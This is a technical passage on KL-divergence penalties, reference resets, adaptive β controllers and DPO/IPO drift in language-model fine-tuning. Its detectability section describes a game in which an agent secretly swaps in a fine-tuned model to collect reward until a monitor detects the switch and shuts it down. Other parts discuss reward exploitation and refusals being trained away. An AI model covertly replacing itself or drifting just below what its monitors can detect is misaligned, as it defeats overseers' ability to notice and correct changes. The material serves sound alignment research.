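The penalty can eventually block further progress in a long reinforcement learning run. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a β of only 0.0001. To keep the penalty from blocking progress, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Continuing the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop in programming scores. The later runs also changed the data, rewards and answer lengths, so the overall gains don't show how much the resets helped.

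*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the reference model at fixed intervals. The training rewards shorter reasoning, and the penalty keeps the model from shortening its answers so fast that it loses the ability to reason.

Resets weaken the tie to the original model predictably. With a fixed reward, each stage applies the factor exp(r/β) from the closed-form optimum once. After k stages the combined factor is exp(kr/β), the same as in the optimum for a fixed reference with weight β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this equivalence. In the refusal example with the faulty reward, ten stages at β = 1 therefore leave as few refusals as a single run at β = 0.1.

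The derivation assumes that every stage converges, and in practice resets can do better than a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise posts and scored the summaries with a separate "gold" reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5% without and 82.0% with). For the Pythia model, neither a smaller fixed β nor a β that shrank at each stage matched the resets. The researchers attribute this to long stages settling in flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

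Resets helped less consistently on general instructions, where they did better than an ordinary KL penalty at one model size and worse at two. These experiments concern the first purpose of the penalty, which is to limit reward exploitation. They do not show that resets preserve earlier behaviour, and the derivation suggests that the model gradually loses that behaviour as resets are applied.

Moving references also appear in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced TR-DPO, which updates the reference in one of two ways. A hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ steps. A soft update mixes the parameters at every step:

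new reference = α × current model + (1 − α) × old reference

On a small Pythia model, values of α around 0.5 to 0.6 worked well. At α = 0.6, the original parameters make up only 0.01% of the reference after ten steps, so the penalty barely ties the model to its starting point.

Gorbatovski and colleagues intended their method, TR-DPO, to let the model move away from the original, which they argue is harmless if quality improves. They report that its win rate was 8.4% higher than DPO's on summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. In summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, TR-DPO was slightly better than DPO on two models and slightly worse on two others.

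### Anchoring to the original and current models

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise distance from both the initial model π₀ and the current policy π_t:

β [α KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t)]

The two terms provably act like a single penalty towards a blend of the models, proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α), where α is the share of the penalty that goes to the initial model.

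This keeps a permanent but weaker tie to the initial model. If the reward r is fixed and each stage converges, π_t is proportional to π₀ exp(s r/β), where s starts at 0 and each stage replaces it with 1 + (1 − α)s. As s approaches 1/α, the policy approaches the one obtained with a fixed reference and a penalty weight of αβ. The next table shows the probability of refusing in the same example, with β = 1.

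| Stages | Resets only (α = 0) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.55 |

A small α therefore mostly delays the loss of refusals rather than preventing it, but α = 0.5 stops the loss at a tolerable level in this example.

In tests of summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, answers from the method, called DAR, beat those of the initial model 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Almost none of that advantage came from harmlessness, where DAR scored 85.8% and GRPO 85.5%. Loosening the tie to the initial model by lowering α raised performance, but at α = 0 the answers became needlessly long and 8% had no proper ending. He et al. interpret this as reward exploitation, so even a small tie to the initial model appears useful.

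### Drift adds up across stages

If a developer limits each of three stages to 1 nat of KL divergence from the previous model, the final model can still be more than 3 nats from the original, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do obey it, so going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B.

In the toy model, the KL is half the squared distance between the means, so a stage of 1 nat moves the mean by √2. Three stages in the same direction move it by 3√2, which puts the KL from the first model at 9 nats. Ten stages give 100 nats. Drift grows this fast only when the stages all move the mean in the same direction. In several dimensions, three perpendicular moves would give 3 nats.

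Rare answers can make the total divergence much larger. Suppose the first model gives some answer a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is not unusual for one particular long text. Raising that probability to 1% gives a reverse KL of 0.94 nats, and a second stage that raises it to 35% gives 0.97 nats. Each stage stays under 1 nat, but the final model is 34 nats from the first. The total can be arbitrarily large if the answer is rare enough at the start.

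Readers can miss this build-up if a training log reports only the KL from the latest reference. The next table shows the toy model with m = 4 and β = 1, with the reference reset after each stage converges.

| Stage | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from first model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 7.0 |

The logged KL falls towards zero while the real drift approaches 8 nats, the same as with no penalty. A limit on each stage, or a feedback controller that holds each stage to a target, would not reveal the problem either if the measurement restarts from zero at every reset. A developer who resets the reference needs to keep the first model and measure the KL from it at every stage.

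## Setting a limit on divergence instead of a weight

A developer can also set a limit on drift and let an algorithm find the weight. During training, the code measures the KL divergence, raising the weight when drift is above the limit and lowering it when drift is below. In the toy model, the weight that holds drift to 0.125 nats depends on the task, but the developer can use the same limit of 0.125 nats for every task.

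### Two adaptive rules

Schulman and colleagues described a simple rule in 2017, in the paper that introduced PPO. After each policy update, the code measures the divergence d between the old policy and the new one, and compares it with a target:

- If d is more than 1.5 times the target, double β.
- If d is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- Otherwise, leave β alone.

With a target of 0.01 nats, β changes only when d is below 0.0067 or above 0.015. Starting from β = 1, four updates might go as follows.

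| Update | Measured d (nats) | Next β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.030 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 2 |

The starting value of β hardly matters, because ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and report that the algorithm isn't very sensitive to them.

This rule limits the size of each update and says nothing about total drift. To anchor a model, the code has to measure KL from the frozen reference, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they wanted runs with different random seeds to end at the same KL. Their controller first computes a relative error and clips it:

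e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

It then changes β in proportion:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

In one experiment their target was 8 nats. Starting from β = 0.1, some possible updates are:

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | Next β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.1020 |
| 8.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1030 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1010 |

β can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. That was fast enough for Ziegler and colleagues, whose runs on writing style had about 2,000 batches. In a 150-step run, β could grow at most twentyfold.

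Ziegler and colleagues call this a "log-space" controller because it changes β in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Each multiplication by 1.02 adds the same amount to log β. The penalty itself is still β × KL, although the name is easy to misread as meaning the logarithm of the penalty. If the KL stays at twice the target, the controller raises β with every update, so each additional nat adds more to the penalty. With a log(KL) penalty, an additional nat would add less as the KL grew.

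Later projects reused the controller with small changes. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1, so β can change by up to 4% per update. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)) and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. It measures the error in nats rather than as a fraction of the target, so α needs retuning if the target changes much.

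The bounds are useful because training starts at the reference, where the KL is zero. Without them, Ziegler and colleagues' rule lowers β by 2% at every update until drift approaches the target. After 100 such updates, β has fallen to 13% of its starting value, and bringing it back takes about as many updates with drift above the target.

### Dual ascent

Dual ascent gets its update rule from the Lagrangian, task loss + λ(KL − ε). Training minimises this over the model's weights and maximises it over the multiplier λ. The derivative with respect to λ is KL − ε, so a gradient step on λ gives

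new λ = max(0, λ + η(KL − ε))

where η is the multiplier's step size. λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is inside it, stopping at zero. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, where the weight never leaves its initial value.

Here is a run of the toy model with m = 4 and a limit of 0.125 nats. Both λ and μ start at zero. Each step updates λ with η = 5, then μ with a learning rate of 0.1.

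| Step | λ | Drift (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.13 |

λ approaches 7, the correct weight, without anyone having to know it beforehand. On the way, drift reaches more than four times the limit, because λ only starts to rise once the model has broken the limit.

The update can also raise λ much faster than it can lower it. The KL can exceed the limit by any amount, but it can fall below it by at most ε because it can't be negative. With these settings, one update at a KL of 8 nats would add 39 to λ, and removing that would take at least 63 updates. A single bad measurement can therefore leave the penalty too strong for a long time.

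### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

A limit can select a solution that no weight would select, as the cosine example in the first section showed. To see why, suppose training can produce only three models.

| Model | Drift (nats) | Task loss | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 3 | Total at β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
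| C | 3 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

C has the lowest total when β is below 3, and A has the lowest when β is above 3. B never has the lowest total, because it beats A only when β is below 2 and beats C only when β is above 3.5.

On a graph of task loss against drift, the straight line from A to C passes through a loss of 7 at 1 nat. B has a loss of 8 there, so it lies above the line, on a concave (upward-bulging) stretch of the trade-off curve. A weighted sum adds loss and drift in fixed proportion, so for any β, at least one of A and C has a lower total than B. A limit of 1 nat rules out C, and B has a lower task loss than A, so B is the best point allowed.

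The same problem came up in particle physics when the CMS Collaboration trained a network to separate rare collisions from ordinary ones while keeping its two outputs statistically independent. Its paper, *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025), explains that tuning the weights of several losses can miss part of a concave trade-off curve.

Concave stretches may be less of a problem for reference anchoring than this example suggests. A system that used A for two thirds of its answers and C for the rest would have an average task loss of 7 and a drift of at most 1 nat, which is better than B. If training could reach every distribution over answers, it could reach this mixture, and the curve would have no concave stretch. The concave stretch appears only because the network or the optimiser can't reach the mixture.

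### Damping

Plain dual ascent doesn't solve the three-model problem by itself, because at any moment it is still minimising a weighted sum. It would pick C, raise λ past 3, switch to A, lower λ below 3 and switch back. The augmented Lagrangian method prevents this by adding a squared term:

task loss + λ(KL − ε) + (c/2)(KL − ε)²

With a limit of 1 nat, λ = 2 and c = 2, the totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, so B now has the lowest. Its KL equals the limit, so λ stops changing.

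(This is the version for hitting a target exactly. For an upper limit, the method stops adding the squared term once the model is safely inside.)

The cosine problem works the same way. At the solution for ε = 0.5, the Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.15, so training moves away from the solution. The squared term adds 0.75c, which makes the curvature positive once c exceeds about 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain dual ascent didn't converge on this problem, but that with enough damping it found the right answer at every limit they tested.

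Their damping came from PI control, short for proportional–integral, a standard method in engineering. The integral part is the running total of past errors, which is what dual ascent already keeps in λ. The proportional part responds to the current error. In code, this means adding one term to the update:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(KL − ε) + ω(KL − previous KL))

The extra term raises λ as soon as drift starts growing, even inside the limit, and holds it back when drift is shrinking. In the toy run above, setting ω = 20 lowers the peak drift from 0.53 to 0.25 nats. Drift also approaches the limit more slowly, and is 0.16 nats after ten steps, compared with 0.13 without damping.

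Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that the two kinds of damping are closely related. Differentiating the augmented Lagrangian gives the KL an effective weight of λ + c(KL − ε), a running total plus a term proportional to the current error. For exact targets, the two methods train the model identically if ω = c and the starting points match. For upper limits, their paths can differ, but they converge to the same solutions. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also show that more damping reduces oscillation and makes more solutions reachable, but too much slows convergence. The right amount depends on the solution, so ω has to be tuned.

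The proof assumes one gradient step on the model for each update of λ. Reinforcement learning code often takes several steps on each batch of answers, in which case Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend putting the squared term in the loss explicitly.

PID control adds a third term that depends on how fast the error is changing. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used it to hold the KL near 0.15 across model sizes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). In five runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median weight was between 0.09 and 0.20, although the weight peaked at 7.76 in one run.

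### Constrained RLHF

Language-model training can also limit the reward instead of drift. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained the policy to reach, but not exceed, the score past which more reward goes with worse answers. They called this score the proxy point.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a human-written reply and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic text measures stood in for human ratings. The researchers tried several arrangements:

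| Method | What it optimises | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | Weighted sum of rewards | KL |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of rewards | KL, and each reward at most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Lowest KL | Each reward at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Lowest KL | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The last two methods scored best, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Both reverse the usual problem by minimizing drift while requiring a given reward. All-PPO did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability.

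The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since the researchers used ten runs to tune the reward weights for ordinary PPO and ten to find the proxy points. But it doesn't show that a limit on drift beats a penalty, because ordinary PPO already limited drift with an adaptive KL coefficient, so the methods differed in which quantity they limited.

Moskovitz and colleagues also had to squash the multipliers into a fixed range, because noise made them unstable, and use little or no momentum when updating them, because otherwise they stayed high long after the model had met its limits. Known guarantees for this kind of training apply to the average of all the policies produced during training, but a developer deploys only the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes damped updates to extend the guarantees to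 that last policy.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies a learned multiplier to the predicted harmfulness of answers. In both of these safety methods, the multiplier determines how heavily breaking a safety requirement is penalized, but someone still has to choose a fixed β for the drift penalty.

### How much a limit gains over a tuned weight

Well-tuned fixed weights often do about as well as adaptive methods. Schulman and colleagues compared several versions of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best adaptive KL target scored 0.74 and the best fixed β scored 0.72. Clipping, which limits the incentive to change a token's or action's probability too far in one update, scored 0.82 without any KL penalty. The CMS Collaboration found that its constrained method needed fewer training runs than tuning by hand, but the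 models it used in its search for new particles worked with hand-tuned weights. In the multi-task experiments described earlier, weights found by search were also competitive with automatic ones.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints when a model has to meet a requirement, but they accept that moderate tuning of a penalty can be enough when any acceptable trade-off will do. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for dual ascent, 15 brought the average to 70%. Accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that exceeded the requirement by the least.

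Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between the neighbouring coefficients 1 and 2.15 might well have found one that worked. The test mostly shows that a step size is easier to choose than a weight. The extra computation was 5% in this test and under 2% in another.

A limit probably has little advantage over a tuned weight if a developer is doing a single fine-tuning run and can sweep over several weights. It is more useful when a developer fine-tunes many models, or fine-tunes on many tasks, and wants comparable drift in all of them, because the right weight would be different each time.

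### Choosing the coefficient by detectability

Neither approach determines how much drift is right. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee et al., 2026) derives an amount from a game in which an agent secretly replaces the reference model with a fine-tuned one and collects a reward for every answer. A monitor reads the answers and shuts the system down once it has enough statistical evidence of the switch. The agent tries to maximize its total reward before the shutdown.

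If the monitor accepts a false-alarm probability of α, the best possible test needs about

log(1/α) / KL

answers on average to detect the switch. This approximation is accurate when α is very small. For α = 0.05 and a drift of 0.15 nats per answer, it gives about 20 answers. The agent's total reward is the average reward per answer times this number, and log(1/α) is a constant, so the agent should maximise

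average reward / KL

The highest achievable ratio of reward to KL, written β\*, is the most reward the agent can get for each nat of drift. No policy can have a reward above β\* × KL, and the best policy reaches this bound. The best policy therefore maximises reward − β\* × KL, which is the ordinary penalised objective with β = β\*.

To find β\*, Harris and colleagues train a model with some β and compute its reward minus β × KL. β is too small if the result is positive and too large if it is negative. Each test halves the remaining range, so narrowing it from a width of 1 (β between 0 and 1) to 0.01 takes seven training runs, about as much compute as an ordinary sweep.

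The game only makes sense if the reference model's average reward is negative. Otherwise the agent could leave the model unchanged and collect rewards forever without detection. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's average reward and a further margin ρ, which they set by hand and describe as the smallest improvement that makes training worthwhile.

This margin determines the answer. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The closed-form optimum then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). Setting reward minus β × KL to zero gives

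−ρ + σ²/β − σ²/(2β) = 0, so β\* = σ²/(2ρ)

The resulting drift is 2ρ²/σ² nats. With σ = 1, a margin of 0.1 gives β\* = 5 and a drift of 0.02 nats, and a margin of 0.2 gives β\* = 2.5 and a drift of 0.08 nats. Doubling the margin quadruples the drift. With this method, the developer chooses ρ instead of β. ρ may be easier to think about because it is in units of reward, but choosing it still determines how far the model will move.

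In small experiments, Harris and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B on the single prompt "Once upon a time", rewarding longer answers, and had another model rate the coherence of the stories. Their method selected models near the bend in the curve, where answers were longer but coherence had not yet fallen sharply. For Qwen, a sweep with the same number of runs mostly produced models nearer the two extremes. Harris and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and they did not test whether a model trained this way keeps refusing harmful requests.

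### Lag, noise and impossible limits

Adaptive weights can fail in ways that fixed weights can't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a test in which PPO with an adaptive controller, starting at β = 0.05, gained reward at first and then lost it in the middle of the run. The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far from the original that the KL term dominated the reward. A low weight early in training lets drift build up, and the later correction can undo some of what the model has learned.

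Noise in the KL estimate is worst for tight limits. In the toy model, the k1 estimate from one answer has a standard deviation of √(2 × KL). At a true drift of 0.15 nats, an average over 512 answers has a typical error of 0.024 nats, or 16% of the drift. At 8 nats, the error would be about 2% of the drift. Averaging over several batches reduces the noise, and *Safe RLHF* does this for its harm scores, but a moving average also responds more slowly. When λ is close to zero, noise also biases it upward, because high estimates raise λ but low ones can't take it below zero. As a result, a small penalty applies even when the model is inside the limit.

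A controller can also make a broken estimator look like a limit that is too strict for any model. If the code puts k1 directly in the loss, the penalty has no average effect on drift, so a model above the limit stays there and the controller raises the weight indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues describe such growth in the weight as a common sign that no model can satisfy the limit.

A limit on drift alone should be possible to satisfy, because the reference model has zero drift. A likely exception is when the developer has compressed the reference to save memory, since the new model may then be over the limit before training starts. The limit can also conflict with another requirement. In the toy model with m = 4, a task loss of 2 or less requires at least 2 nats of drift, so adding a limit of 0.125 nats makes the problem impossible to solve, and both multipliers grow without bound.

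### Which limit to choose

There is no general rule for choosing ε, and published targets are hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, which is about 0.33 nats per token. Schulman and colleagues tested targets of 0.003 to 0.03 nats, but these applied to single updates of robot controllers.

Work on reward limits suggests that the choice of limit needs care. When Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds 10% too high or too low, the final score fell. They could find good thresholds only because they had a separate measure of quality to check against. They also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, with occasional checks against that measure, which worked well and took much less total training time. This search covered only two thresholds, within a fairly narrow range.

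A developer could choose a drift limit in the same way, by training with several limits and measuring refusals at each. This still requires a sweep, but the chosen limit, measured in nats, may transfer better to another task than a weight would. The developer could instead constrain the behaviour itself, for example by requiring a minimum refusal rate on a set of harmful requests. That works only for behaviours the developer has thought to measure, whereas a drift limit at least restricts changes that nobody is testing for.

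## What β controls in direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning, β multiplies an estimate of the KL divergence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has a β and a frozen reference model, but its loss contains no KL term. It trains on stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so it needs no reward model and no new answers from the policy. Its β controls how far training separates the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, relative to the reference model, which affects drift only indirectly.

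### From the optimum to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method by running the closed-form optimum backwards. The optimum gives the best policy for a known reward, so rearranging it gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so log Z cancels. The loss for a pair is then

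−log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

The gap Δ starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the reference model does. The reference model only sets the zero point. Code can compute the reference model's log probabilities for the stored answers once, before training, and then unload the reference model.

### Where the pull on a pair fades

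The size of the loss's derivative, βσ(−βΔ), measures how strongly training pulls the two answers apart. The β in front makes the pull stronger, but the β inside the sigmoid makes it fade sooner as Δ grows.

When βΔ, the input to the sigmoid, reaches 4 for a preference pair, that pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to 3.6% of its starting value. This requires a gap Δ of 40 nats with β = 0.1, but only 8 nats with β = 0.5.

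| Gap Δ (nats) | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 0.000000001 |

At the start of training, the higher β gives a gradient five times as large as the lower β does. The two gradients are equal when the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model, reaches about 5 nats. Beyond that, the lower β gives the larger gradient.

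These gaps are for whole answers, with log probabilities summed over tokens. Averaging over tokens instead of summing changes the effective β, as it does with a KL penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists averaging among common DPO mistakes and suggests values of β from 0.05 to 0.5.

### Drift that the loss does not register

A KL divergence averages over every answer the model might give, whereas Δ depends on only two. Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer is a polite refusal and the rejected answer is a rude refusal. The data contain no compliant answer. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9, as in the running example, and gives each of these two refusals with probability 0.45.

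| Model | Polite refusal | Rude refusal | Complies | Gap Δ (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.23 |

Models A and B have the same loss at every β because both make the polite refusal nine times as likely as the other response. The losses match even though model A now refuses more politely and model B has almost stopped refusing.

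The loss doesn't directly reward the move to B. If each answer had its own adjustable logit, training would raise one refusal's logit, lower the other's and leave compliance's unchanged. But a language model uses the same weights for all its answers. The two refusals probably share many words, so lowering the probability of one can lower both, and the lost probability then moves to other answers, which can include compliance.

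Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. The probability of both sequences fell during training, and sequences outside the data gained a substantial share. They also prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while assigning probability to answers outside the training data.

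A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its own output. Their average log-ratio is then roughly minus the forward KL, so it must fall as the model moves away from the reference. In the same paper's summarisation experiments, win rates first improved as the log-ratio fell, then declined.

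Those experiments used seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Lower β led to higher final KL, so β does influence drift in practice. With a low β, models usually did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse as the KL kept rising. The smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings. The DPO loss had little relationship with win rate, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training.

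DPO can still achieve high reward for a given amount of drift from the reference model. In a 2023 test on writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This shows a good trade-off between reward and KL on the prompts tested, but DPO has no mechanism to hold the KL at a chosen level.

### Correcting for stored answers

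Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's implicit anchoring weakens as the model drifts. Near Δ = 0, the loss is approximately

log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8

The middle term rewards a larger gap, and the squared term limits its growth. If the current policy generates the answers, the squared term's average gradient is proportional to the reverse-KL gradient. DPO's answers come from an earlier model, so this relation holds only while the policy is still close to that model. Once the policy has moved further away, the squared term can lower the probability of both stored answers and raise the probability of answers outside the data.

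Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction of the squared term's gradient with that of the true KL gradient in an example with four possible answers. The directions agreed well at high β, but their similarity fell quickly at low β and could become negative. In those cases, the squared term, which serves as the implicit anchor, pushed the model away from the reference model.

Their correction multiplies each pair's loss by an importance ratio,

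w = [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

with an upper limit on w to control noise. (The printed formula has a max where a cap needs a min.)

In summarisation tests with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary DPO at β = 0.01 peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version of DPO kept improving or stayed level, and its KL settled at about 30 nats per answer. At β = 0.1, the weighted version drifted further from the reference model than the other methods and performed better. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

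The correction works partly by stopping training early. As both stored answers in a pair lose probability, w shrinks and the pair has less effect on training. This limits further drift, but a pair with almost no weight can't reverse earlier drift, and the loss still never includes unseen answers.

### Near-unanimous preferences

DPO has another weakness when annotators almost always agree. If a fraction p of them prefer one answer, the loss for that pair alone is lowest at

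Δ = (1/β) log [p / (1 − p)]

As p approaches 1, this gap grows without limit. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that when everyone agrees, the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability for any value of β. In practice, preferences often look unanimous because a pair with only one label can't show disagreement, even if 20% of people would disagree with that label. Conflicting labels on similar pairs may weaken this effect.

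In reinforcement learning, developers regularise the reward model, so it never learns the infinite rewards that unanimous labels imply. DPO lacks this partial protection because it has no separate reward model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

This loss, in which β is written as τ, has a target gap and pushes the gap back down if it exceeds the target. The table gives the best gap for a single pair.

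| Share of annotators who agree | DPO, β = 0.1 (nats) | DPO, β = 0.5 (nats) | IPO, β = 0.1 (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5.0 |

In a test with three answers and a consistent ranking, DPO put all the probability on the top answer for every β tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was high. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, IPO also generally reached lower KLs than DPO at the same β.

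IPO doesn't solve the problem of unseen answers. It limits the ratio between the two answers in a pair without keeping either one close to its own reference probability, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Models A and B above also have the same IPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that their loss has infinitely many optima when the data omit some answers.

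### Does a higher β cause more drift or less?

Following the original DPO paper, β is usually described as the strength of the KL constraint, so raising it keeps the model closer to the reference. Several 2026 papers describe the opposite effect. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, writes that high β "amplifies updates and causes excessive drift". *SP^2DPO* (2026) also associates smaller values with tighter anchoring. Notation adds to the confusion, since *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the KL weight as 1/β.

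The two accounts describe different stages of training. Raising β increases the initial gradient but reduces the gap at which the gradient fades. Kruzhilov (2026) measured both effects in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. With plain gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient, the initial gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β.

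Suppose that training effectively stops once the pull falls below some threshold g. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = g gives a final gap of

Δ = (1/β) log(β/g − 1)

If β is below 2g, the pull is too weak from the start and the model hardly changes. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6g and shrinks above that. Kruzhilov estimated g at about 0.0006 for one set of runs, so in those runs the model should hardly change when β is below about 0.0012, and the gap should be largest at about 0.0028.

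| β | Predicted gap (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 13 |

The measured drift also rose and then fell as β increased. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final KL was near zero at the smallest β, 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size. For β between 0.01 and 0.2, this cancels the β that multiplies the pull, so changing β mainly affects where the pull fades. The cancellation fails only at very small values, such as 10⁻⁶, where Kruzhilov's models barely changed.

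| Training conditions | Effect of raising β |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent, short run or very small β | More drift |
| Plain gradient descent, longer run and larger β | Less drift |
| AdamW, β between 0.01 and 0.2 | Usually less drift |
| Training to the optimum, annotators sometimes disagree | Smaller gap, usually less drift |
| Training to the optimum, every label unanimous | No effect on the optimum |

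The usual account is therefore the better guide for ordinary DPO runs, although it describes a tendency and not a limit on the KL.

Kruzhilov also shows that developers can't compare runs with different β by their loss. With plain gradient descent, halving β and doubling the learning rate can leave the loss curve almost unchanged, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Two such runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KLs differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on an instruction-following benchmark by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset the KLs differed tenfold.

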